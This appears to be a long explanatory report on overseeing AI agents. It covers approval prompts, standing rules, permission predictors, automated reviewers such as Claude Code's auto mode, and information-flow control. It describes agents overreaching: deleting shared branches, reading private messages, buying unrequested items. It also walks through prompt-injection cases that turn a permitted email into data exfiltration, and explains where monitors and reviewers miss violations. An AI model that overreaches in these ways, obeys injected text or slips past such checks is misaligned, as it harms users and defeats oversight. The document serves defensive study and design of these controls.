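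Green's proposal would keep human review. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing and show experimental evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If the agency adopted the algorithm, it would have to keep monitoring how staff used it.

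A government department might be able to run such experiments, but the bookkeeper's employer has eleven staff and no way to recruit test participants. The developer of a product that thousands of small firms use is better placed to run them, since one study could inform all of those firms.

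## Do better prompts and standing rules improve decisions?

A developer can change what an approval prompt shows, or let users write standing rules that settle some decisions before the agent starts work. Two experiments from the second half of 2026 tested these remedies on people. Prompts with more information led to fewer unsafe approvals but took longer to read. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but people who wrote them allowed more overreach by the agent than people who decided on each action.

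### A permitted email with forbidden contents

Some of the prompts Zhong and colleagues found in public reports showed a command but not its effects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which even the effect of the next step looks harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains a prompt injection, and because of it the agent fills a file called report.csv with the unsummarised rows of the invoices. It then requests approval to email this file to the auditor.

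Nothing in that request looks wrong. The user has permitted the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The email breaks the user's restriction only because of what the agent did several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure. They distinguish it from a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, which a reviewer can see in the request itself. A complete log of the agent's steps would contain the evidence, but the reviewer would have to find and connect the relevant entries.

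Their alternative is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent by quoting the original restriction word for word.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the actual tool, file and recipient, as recorded by separate software and not as described by the agent, and the software checks again if any of them change after approval.
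3. Compose the consequence, which means stating in one place what the action and the relevant earlier steps add up to.
4. Keep every claim checkable by linking it to the recorded events and showing any gaps in the evidence as gaps.

In the invoice case, the statement above the buttons says that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. It does not call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. A file of totals could also be described as coming from raw rows, so the reviewer might need to open the linked events to see that the agent copied the rows instead of adding them up.

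The software behind the screen, which Hossain and colleagues call a monitor, tracks where each file came from. If the agent reads several files and then writes a new one, the monitor treats the new file as derived from all of them, even if the agent used only one. This keeps sensitive data from going untracked but can make a harmless file look suspect. The monitor labels each action as allowed, a violation, or, when the record is incomplete, unknown.

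A screen like this could have shown the bookkeeper that the attachment came from the payroll folder. But there would have been no restriction to quote, because she had never told the agent to keep wage data inside the firm.

### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to decide on twelve requests from an agent, six of them malicious. That gave 960 decisions, with 120 on malicious requests and 120 on harmless ones for each interface.

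| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
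| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 with the ordinary prompt to 39 with the full log. They fell to 29 with the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence.

That last difference is uncertain because only 20 people used each interface. After adjusting for task type and differences between participants, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range with a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may be no better than the log.

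The ledger saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, with no meaningful difference in workload. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it doubled the time and raised the workload score by more than half. A well-arranged screen seems to spare people some of the work of figuring out what happened, but they still have to read the evidence.

The log's advantage over the ordinary prompt may be smaller in practice. The two simplest interfaces did not show the user's restriction, and the volunteers were reviewing someone else's task. People who had set the task themselves would remember at least some of what they had forbidden.

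The ledger did not reduce unsafe approvals when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In these cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger, and the same proportion with the log. Hossain and colleagues think a single statement may be too compressed for data that has passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

In the study of Magentic-UI, green ticks beside the agent's claims made people more confident in wrong answers. The ledger shows no verdict, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. But every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but mistaken statement could produce the automation bias they want to prevent, and that the next study should include mistaken statements.

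### When the monitor misses the violation

Such mistakes would occur, since in a separate test without human reviewers the monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations (89.2 per cent), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It did worse on cumulative violations, which people also find hard to see, recognising 86 per cent of them compared with 95 per cent of local ones. A reviewer cannot count on the screen to show a violation that the monitor has missed.

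The monitor relied heavily on the user's own restriction. When Hossain and colleagues stopped it from comparing actions with that restriction, it detected only 37.5 per cent of cumulative violations and raised false alerts on 12.5 per cent of harmless requests. General warnings about sensitive actions were a poor substitute, which is a problem for users who, like the bookkeeper, don't think to forbid anything.

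The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Without this blocking, an agent based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B carried out a forbidden action in 43.3 per cent of the runs that contained an attack. When the monitor blocked every action it judged a violation or "unknown", this fell to 5 per cent, and the agent still completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. A second small model gave similar results. Both models are far weaker than those in current products, so the 43.3 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often today's agents would fall for such an attack.

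Incomplete records are a more lasting problem. When the researchers withheld part of the record from the monitor, it blocked whatever it could not trace, and the agent completed only 76.7 per cent of harmless tasks. Many real tools do not report everything they do. Hossain and colleagues suggest referring the "unknown" cases to a person and stating exactly which evidence is missing.

### Rules that left the decision for later

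Standing rules should spare people from judging each request under pressure. Yan tested this in August 2026 on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

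One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model had already screened the actions, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Each participant in the third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

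People who wrote rules blocked 39.6 per cent of the overreach, compared with 59.6 per cent for people who approved every action and 53.9 per cent for those with automated screening. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Yan found a statistically reliable difference between the people who wrote rules and those who approved every action, but not between the people who wrote rules and those with automated screening.

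The main reason is that most rules left the decision to be made later, by the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 rule-writers faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "ask" rules returned 199 of these to them as prompts, and they approved 133. "Allow" rules let through another 15, and "never" rules blocked 31.

The rules blocked about two-thirds of the overreach where people had committed to "allow" or "never", while people who had chosen "ask" blocked one-third. Committing may not have caused the difference, since people who choose "never" probably dislike such actions more to begin with.

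"Ask" was an understandable choice. Three of the categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked necessary work. Mixed categories don't fully explain the choice, though. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking any necessary actions. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask". They could not know in advance what the assistant would try.

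A real product would add errors, because its software has to work out which rule covers which tool. Yan built a classifier for this and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14 per cent of the forbidden tools and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, so these error rates may be higher than usual. In the main experiment, Yan categorised every action by hand, so classification errors let none of the overreach through.

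### Why the rule-writers approved more

When the same overreach appeared in a prompt, the rule-writers approved it more often than either other group did. The table shows the share of prompts each group approved.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Automated screening | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
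| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Approval fatigue is an unlikely cause, because the rule-writers saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who approved everything and 10 for those with automated screening.

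Part of the gap comes from who saw the prompts. Participants who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompt about reading bank transactions, so the third column leaves out the people most opposed to it. But this can't explain the whole gap. Of all the overreach the rule-writers faced, including what their rules handled automatically, 60 per cent still went ahead, compared with 40 per cent among people who approved every action.

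Some of the overreach also looked helpful. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but confirming a flight is sensible, and nearly everyone allowed it. Yan counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not it does harm, so some approvals may have been good decisions. Leaving out the airport call lowers the approval rates to 32, 40 and 61 per cent but hardly changes the gaps between them. Rule-writers also approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

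Assignment to groups was only partly random. Yan first assigned everyone at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone to bring its size closer to that of the others. Among the 94 participants from the first stage, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, so the later recruits did not create the result. However, only 16 of those 94 wrote rules, compared with about 31 expected if participants had an equal chance of joining each group. More people may have abandoned the version with the extra step, and those who finished it could have been unusual.

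The experiment does not show why the rule-writers approved so much. People who have just set their own limits may feel that they have already made the important decisions, and treat later prompts as a formality. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, although the rule-writers had the least protection. The experiment was also a simulation with no money or messages at stake, and it lasted about eleven minutes.

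### Predicting what the user would choose

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the answers. In 2026, Wu, Yang and colleagues built a predictor in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, which Wang, Li and Tian call AutoPermissions in their survey. They first asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant, and excluded two people's responses because they were invalid. For each of 20 requests, such as retrieving last year's tax details, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with particular tools. They could choose to always share, share this once, refuse this once, or never share.

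The predictor combines a language model with collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives a description of the person (age range, education, gender, experience with AI, attitude to privacy) and their past decisions, each listed with its request, tool and type of data. Collaborative filtering predicts the person's decisions from those of participants who made similar ones, and passes its most confident predictions to the language model as extra examples.

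The combined system was 85.1 per cent accurate overall. It granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8 per cent of those they had allowed.

The benefit depended on having past decisions to learn from. Without any, the predictor was right 66.9 per cent of the time. Granting every request would have been right 69 per cent of the time, the share that people allowed in the test, but it would also have granted all the requests they refused. With a history of one to four requests, the predictor's accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent.

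The system predicted every decision correctly for hobbies and fitness goals, where mistakes matter least. For payment details it predicted only 59 per cent correctly, and it refused most of the requests that people had allowed. Across the finance domain, it wrongly refused 28 per cent of permitted requests. Wrong grants were most common in the social domain, at 23 per cent.

A more cautious version predicts only when its confidence is high. Its predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time but covered 25.9 per cent of requests, leaving the user to answer the rest. Out of every 100 requests, it would remove about 26 prompts and get one or two of those decisions wrong.

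These figures also cover only the decisions people were willing to make in advance. Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on the answers "always" and "never", which made up about 45 per cent of responses to requests for data the task required. In the other 55 per cent, people wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Participants in Yan's experiment were also reluctant to decide in advance, and chose "ask" for most of their rules.

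A predictor can also copy people's mistakes. Some requests in the study included data the task did not need, and when participants believed such data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78 per cent of the time. *Ajar* (2026), a benchmark for agent defences, shows how hard this copying is to test without real people. It runs a similar predictor either with no history or with a history made from the benchmark's own correct answers, which is equivalent to the history of a user who has never approved anything carelessly.

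### From one decision to a general rule

A system can also turn a single decision into an explicit rule, unlike a predictor, whose generalisations are not shown to the user. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested this approach as one of six permission designs in *Janus*, a test environment that runs an agent with interchangeable ways of involving the user and evaluates them automatically. They tried each design in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user.

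According to Yan's summary of the results, a rule that suited the original decision might not fit a later one. This could happen with an ambiguous request that Brigham and colleagues describe, in which someone emails the agent to ask for the details of a family reunion. Often only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative or a stranger. If the user recognises a cousin and allows the reply, the system might turn this into the rule "share family events with people who ask", and the next stranger to ask would get the details too. A rule limited to the cousin's address would avoid this but would save the user far fewer prompts.

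No single design worked best in every context. User input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and AI assistance could reduce the mental effort of deciding. But these results depended on whether the simulated user behaved realistically, which included imitating a person who tires of prompts. The finding about mental effort needs checking with people, because simulated users don't have limited attention as people do.

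Other proposals are meant to keep a standing rule close to the user's original decision. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* reuses an approval only for the same tool, and only when what the agent passes to it stays within set limits. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to one person, the system could offer an "allow" rule for that recipient. The user would have to confirm the rule, and the system would still ask about new recipients. Yan also recommends that, before users choose an "ask" rule, the system show them examples of what it would ask them about.

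### Who benefits, and what gets blocked

For the non-specialists in Yan's experiment, the main benefit of standing rules was fewer interruptions. Rule-writers spent 129 seconds on permissions, compared with 142 for people who had to decide on each action, a difference that could be due to chance. About 31 of those 129 seconds went on writing the rules, which they would not have to do again the next day. The rules did little to block legitimate work. In the first, randomised stage, rule-writers let the assistant complete 3.8 percentage points more of the necessary actions than people who decided on each one. They were more permissive towards both wanted and unwanted actions.

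Prediction works best for people whose preferences are consistent. Wu and colleagues' system averaged 97.6 per cent accuracy for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7 per cent for the fifth it predicted worst. It was only 49 per cent accurate for one participant, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. People who make careful distinctions would therefore have the most mistakes to correct, including cases where the system withheld data that their tasks needed.

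More informative prompts have the strongest evidence of preventing unsafe approvals, but that evidence comes from attentive volunteers who saw as many malicious requests as harmless ones. People using the ledger also refused 14.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 8.3 per cent for people using the ordinary prompt. When dangerous requests are rare, these extra refusals can far outnumber the dangerous requests stopped. If an agent made 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, the rates in the experiment imply that switching to the ledger would stop about three more of the ten. Reviewers would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests and spend an extra 47 hours deciding. In practice, people would probably become more willing to approve any request as dangerous ones became rarer, so the ledger would stop fewer dangerous requests and lead to fewer needless refusals.

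The trade-off looks much better if the product asks less often. Suppose it shows a prompt for only 80 of the 10,000 requests, in line with Anthropic's rough estimate of the share of tool calls that are irreversible. Suppose also that those 80 include all ten dangerous requests. The ledger would still stop about three more of the dangerous requests, while adding four refusals of harmless requests and 23 minutes. But something other than the user would have to choose the 80, and any dangerous request it left out would go ahead without a person seeing it.

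## Should an automated reviewer approve actions in place of the user?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model picks out the risky requests and decides what happens to them, so most actions go ahead or are blocked without the user seeing a prompt.

### How auto mode works

Many of an agent's actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. It also allows actions that match the user's own allow-rules. While auto mode is on, however, it ignores very broad rules, such as one that permits any Python command. The reviewer judges the remaining actions, such as shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere on the computer.

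Anthropic's automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and it left out the contents because they can contain prompt injections. A separate check scans incoming content and warns the agent about anything that looks like a hidden instruction.

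This protection leaves the reviewer with less context. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. In the bookkeeper's case, this kind of reviewer could have seen that the attachment came from the payroll folder, but not that its second sheet listed wages.

The reviewer applies more than twenty rules for blocking actions, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (such as by turning off logging), trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or changing systems that other people share. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. One user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server.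 Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The reviewer judges each action in up to two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second, which reasons about the same material at more length. Anthropic tested the original version on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real cases of overreach.

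| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets through more of the overreach. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

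The reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user has said. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code also never automatically approves a tool covered by one of the user's "ask" rules.

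When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the session ends instead. According to Arantic, a third-party guide, auto mode turns on again when the user approves the next action.

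### From preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to the software blog Gaugr. skills.sh's *Auto Mode* describes the first version as a research preview. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen a different default kept it, although Claude Code might show them a one-time offer to switch.

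On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. Automated review therefore now covers people who use Claude for email and documents and may never have answered a coding agent's prompts. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan. Users and administrators can still switch it off.

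### Codex and GitHub Copilot

OpenAI released a similar feature, auto-review, for its Codex agent in April 2026. The agent runs in a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly because they go beyond the sandbox.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to leave the sandbox or use tools that need approval |
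| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and what its tools returned |
| When the agent has to stop | After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | After three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| Default | On | Off |

Codex's reviewer has more information to judge from. In the bookkeeper's case, it could have seen the wages if the agent had opened the second sheet. But it also reads text that could contain a prompt injection, a risk Anthropic chose to avoid. Neither company has published a test that compares the two designs with everything else held equal.

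By default, Codex still sends approval requests to the user, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's Chinese-language guide *权限* ("Permissions") explains that auto-review appears in the ChatGPT desktop app's permissions menu only after the user enables it in the settings.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an automated reviewer works inside OpenAI. Of every 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have received 720 prompts.

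Approval rates are as poor a measure of a model reviewer as of a human one, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial cases of overreach, and it stopped 90.3 per cent of them. They warn that the reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox, and that it could approve a harmless-looking request from an agent hiding its purpose.

Copilot's assisted permissions, which GitHub (2026) released in October, leave more to the user. A model approves only the requests it classifies as clearly safe, and the user gets an ordinary prompt for every other request. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving firm Nuro built something similar, in which a small model approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent the rest to a person. This limits the harm from an overcautious model, because a person can still approve the action. But if the model wrongly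 classifies a dangerous action as safe, the action goes ahead, as it would in the other two products.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic's 1,053 testers reviewed commands in projects that were not their own. The company also analysed flagged sessions from real use, which avoids this problem but has others. In that analysis, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for.

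A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, a reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10. The two percentages count harm scores of 7 or more, but auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

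Most users had chosen their own mode, so someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because a mistake would be serious. Such choices would lead to more severe harm in the manual group even if both kinds of review were equally good.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of each group its systems flagged. If they flagged one in every 1,000 manual sessions and three in every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. The flagging rates could well differ, because an agent that works longer without stopping has more chances to trigger a flag. It also gets more work done, so harm per session would not be an entirely fair measure either.

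Using a model as the grader made it practical to score many sessions in the same way. But the grader had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, the judgment the reviewer most often got wrong in Anthropic's earlier test. If both models read too much consent into a vague request, the reviewer would allow the action and the grader would record it as wanted, making auto mode look safer than it was. Anthropic gives no figures for how often people agreed with the grader.

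Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the old default. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users completed about 25 per cent more code changes. Anthropic and OpenAI both had testers try to defeat their automated reviewers, found weaknesses and began fixing them.

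The results from real sessions agree with those of the tester experiment, and together they make it likely that auto mode stops more harm than users do when they answer prompts in a hurry. They don't establish that auto mode is 2.6 times as safe, even though that is the ratio of the two percentages.

### Who should decide?

Anthropic's case for auto mode depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic set out to test it against an average user clicking through prompts, because that was the level of protection the prompts provided in practice. The argument is strongest for the many people who had turned the prompts off. For them, even a reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement.

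However, Anthropic acknowledges that an average is a poor guide for someone who does read the prompts. The comparison also covers only the old prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that explained the consequences more than halved unsafe approvals. It would be harder for auto mode to outperform people who see a few well-designed prompts, and nobody has tested whether it does.

Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents force users to choose between constant approval prompts and letting a model make decisions they can neither see nor control. They want products to disclose when and how a model makes permission decisions. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting did not disclose this.

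The objection applies less well to Claude Code and Codex, where users can switch the reviewer on and off. Claude Code can print its default rules, and Anthropic lets users list the company servers and storage that the reviewer should trust. Until they do, it trusts only the current folder and the places where that project's code is already stored. OpenAI publishes Codex's review policy and lets users replace it. Users can also ask Codex to retry a refused action, though the reviewer may refuse it again, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

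These controls mostly suit programmers, since a bookkeeper is unlikely to edit a policy file. Even someone who has read the whole policy can't be sure how a model will apply it to the next request, while a standing rule that software enforces exactly is easier to predict.

Wang, Li and Tian argue that only the user can supply some of the information a decision needs, so a better model would not solve the problem. The misses in Anthropic's test support this argument. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not said whether the agent may overwrite the project's shared history.

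But the agent could ask about this before it starts. A reviewer can also block any action the user has not authorised, as auto mode is meant to do. This fails when the user's words seem to cover an action they did not have in mind. For example, the bookkeeper asked for emails to suppliers, and a reviewer could easily treat a supporting document as part of such an email.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to support overseers better instead of giving them a burden they can't manage. On this view, it is too early to replace the overseer, because developers have hardly tried to give people the time and information they need. Replacing the overseer could also make matters worse when the person has to return. Auto mode gives control back to the user after repeated blocks, when the work has probably become difficult and the user may not have paid attention for an hour. The Nuro engineer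 usually runs three or four sessions at once. He started one at ten in the evening that ran until five in the morning, when nobody would have been awake to take over.

Better support takes time, though. People took about half a minute to make a decision with Hossain and colleagues' improved prompt, and no one could spend that long on each of several hundred requests. Automated review of routine actions may save enough of the user's attention to make proper support possible on the rest, provided that the developer uses it for that purpose. For example, an agent could show the user what the reviewer has blocked so far and why before asking them to take over.

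### Fewer decisions for anyone to make

In OpenAI's figures, the sandbox handled 93 per cent of actions without a person or a model having to judge them. If the reviewer keeps receiving harmless requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding a specific folder that the agent often needs. Allowing every Python command would also reduce requests, but would remove much of the protection.

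Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic points out that someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

Information-flow control can help when an agent needs such access, as it does for email, because it follows the data instead of enclosing the agent. Software attaches labels to each piece of data, recording whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces inherits the strictest combination of their labels. If only the bookkeeper and her employer may read the payment file, while the timber merchant may also read his own statement, the permitted readers of a document based on both are:

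{bookkeeper, employer} ∩ {bookkeeper, employer, merchant} = {bookkeeper, employer}

Before the agent sends the document, the software checks the recipients against this list. The merchant is not on it, so the email needs approval. No model has to judge whether the email looks suspicious, and a persuasive prompt injection can't change the labels.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels in a research agent called PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA keeps untrusted text in sealed containers that the planning model can pass between tools without reading the text. If the model opens a container, the software treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted, and consequential actions then need approval. PRUDENTIA builds on an earlier system, FIDES, but also gives the agent these rules so that it can plan actions that trigger fewer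 of them.

It can also ask the user to vouch for a source. Suppose an email contains a list of ten jobs. An agent that opened it without asking would need approval for each job, but if the user confirms that the email is trustworthy, the agent can do all ten after that one decision.

Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 human decisions on average across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent against 75.7). With o3-mini, it completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without any human decision, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an agent that asked before every consequential action.

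On WASP, a second benchmark, PRUDENTIA needed no human decisions and no attack succeeded. But WASP's tasks were to comment on a post or vote for it, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text. Work that depends on an email's contents, like the bookkeeper's, would need more approvals or endorsements.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often the agent would have asked someone, and assumed that person would approve legitimate actions and stop attacks. This assumption is especially important when users can vouch for a source, because a tired user who vouches for an email containing a hidden instruction removes the protection from everything the agent does with that email. Michael and Roesner also consider PRUDENTIA demanding for users, since it still relies on them to override its rules.

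Information-flow control also protects mainly against attackers. PRUDENTIA lets an agent send data if the recipient is allowed to read it or if the agent's decision to send it depends only on trusted information. The second condition lets users send confidential documents deliberately, but it would also let through a mistake by an agent that nobody had attacked. A stricter version could check the recipient every time, but it would prompt users more often. Neither version would have detected that the £1,840 debt no longer existed. Both versions also require someone to label the data correctly, which a firm of eleven people may never have done.

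### Decisions that still need a person

The customers in Vorwerck's article switched back to manual approval for some kinds of work. Their exceptions are more interesting because Anthropic chose whom to feature and all were enthusiastic about auto mode. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each tool call himself when an agent is changing live systems. The Nuro engineer reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to act for him when he communicates with other people.

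Mistakes with live systems, messages and payments are hard to undo and affect other people. A model can screen these actions first and block the obviously bad ones, but someone who knows the recipient or the system should review the rest.

People also have to set the limits within which the other controls work: what a task includes, which folders an agent may open, which outside services to trust and who may read confidential data. An automated reviewer can apply these decisions many times, but if it also made them, an agent that misled it once could gain access for every later task. Most of these decisions come up before work begins or when the work changes, so they rarely need to interrupt anyone.

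Setting these limits at the start would spare the bookkeeper nearly all of the nineteen prompts. She would still have to read each email before it went to a supplier and check the £1,840 before paying it.

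## How can designers find out whether oversight works?

Many AI products depend on a person to check the system's work. In a survey of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. A developer can find out how well people do such checks by working through five steps:

1. Study the task the overseer really does.
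2. List what they must notice and decide, and how each part could fail.
3. Build the interface around that list.
4. Test it with planted faults on people like the intended users.
5. Keep measuring after release.

### Studying the real task

Dhanorkar and colleagues say that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled experiments with artificial tasks and indirect measures. An experiment in which people only have to find errors in a single paragraph is a poor guide to how someone will check an agent's work while filing a VAT return.

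Designers can start with interviews. Roch and colleagues asked 27 security professionals, mostly senior managers, how much autonomy an AI should have in each of their tasks. The participants then sorted the tasks by how feasible and desirable it would be to involve AI. They were happy for it to monitor and analyse large amounts of data, but wanted people to keep communicating with stakeholders and making final decisions that depend on knowing the organisation. Interviews like these show what experts want from a system but not which mistakes they would catch, so researchers also need to watch people work.

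A researcher who sat beside the bookkeeper in March would have learned that she reconciles accounts between other jobs, that credit notes arrive as scanned pages, and that her user account also gives access to the payroll folder. A developer who knew only that the agent had to "reconcile supplier statements" could easily miss all of this.

### Finding where the task can fail

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) treats a human security task as a response to a message. The system sends a warning, notice or instruction, and the person has to pay attention to it, understand it and act on it. Cranor adapted the idea from research on warnings, adding factors that matter in computer security, such as attackers who interfere with the message. The table applies the framework to the prompt for the email to the timber merchant.

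| Component | Question for the designer | The bookkeeper's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Is this the right kind of message, and should it interrupt? | It interrupts her, but so do eighteen others, almost all about harmless actions |
| Impediments | What competes with the message or could tamper with it? | The VAT return competes for her attention |
| Personal variables | What does this person know? | She knows the suppliers and the payroll, but not how the agent picks files |
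| Intentions | Does she believe the message matters, and does she have a reason to take care? | The earlier prompts were harmless, and the return is due today |
| Capabilities | Is she able to do what the message requires? | She can deny the email, and would recognise wage data if she saw it |
| Delivery | Does she notice the message and keep reading? | She recognises the box and clicks |
| Processing | Does she understand it and know what to do? | The file name does not reveal that the second sheet lists wages |
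| Application | Does she remember what she has learned and see that it applies here? | She would have to connect the attachment with the access she granted earlier |
| Behaviour | Can she act correctly and see the result? | One click sends the email, and she sees what went out two hours later |

The framework also covers failures where there was no message. Cranor argues that the missing message is probably part of the cause in these cases. The bookkeeper received no message that the agent had left a credit note unmatched, so she had no particular reason to doubt the £1,840.

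Cranor places this analysis within a four-step process. Designers identify every point where security depends on a person, automate what they can, look for likely failures in the remaining tasks, and then try to prevent them. Automation comes early because the best way to fix a bad prompt may be to remove it. A standing rule could have handled most of the bookkeeper's prompts.

Designers then repeat the process. They may reject an automated method as too unreliable, then reconsider it when tests show that people do even worse. Anthropic made a similar argument for auto mode.

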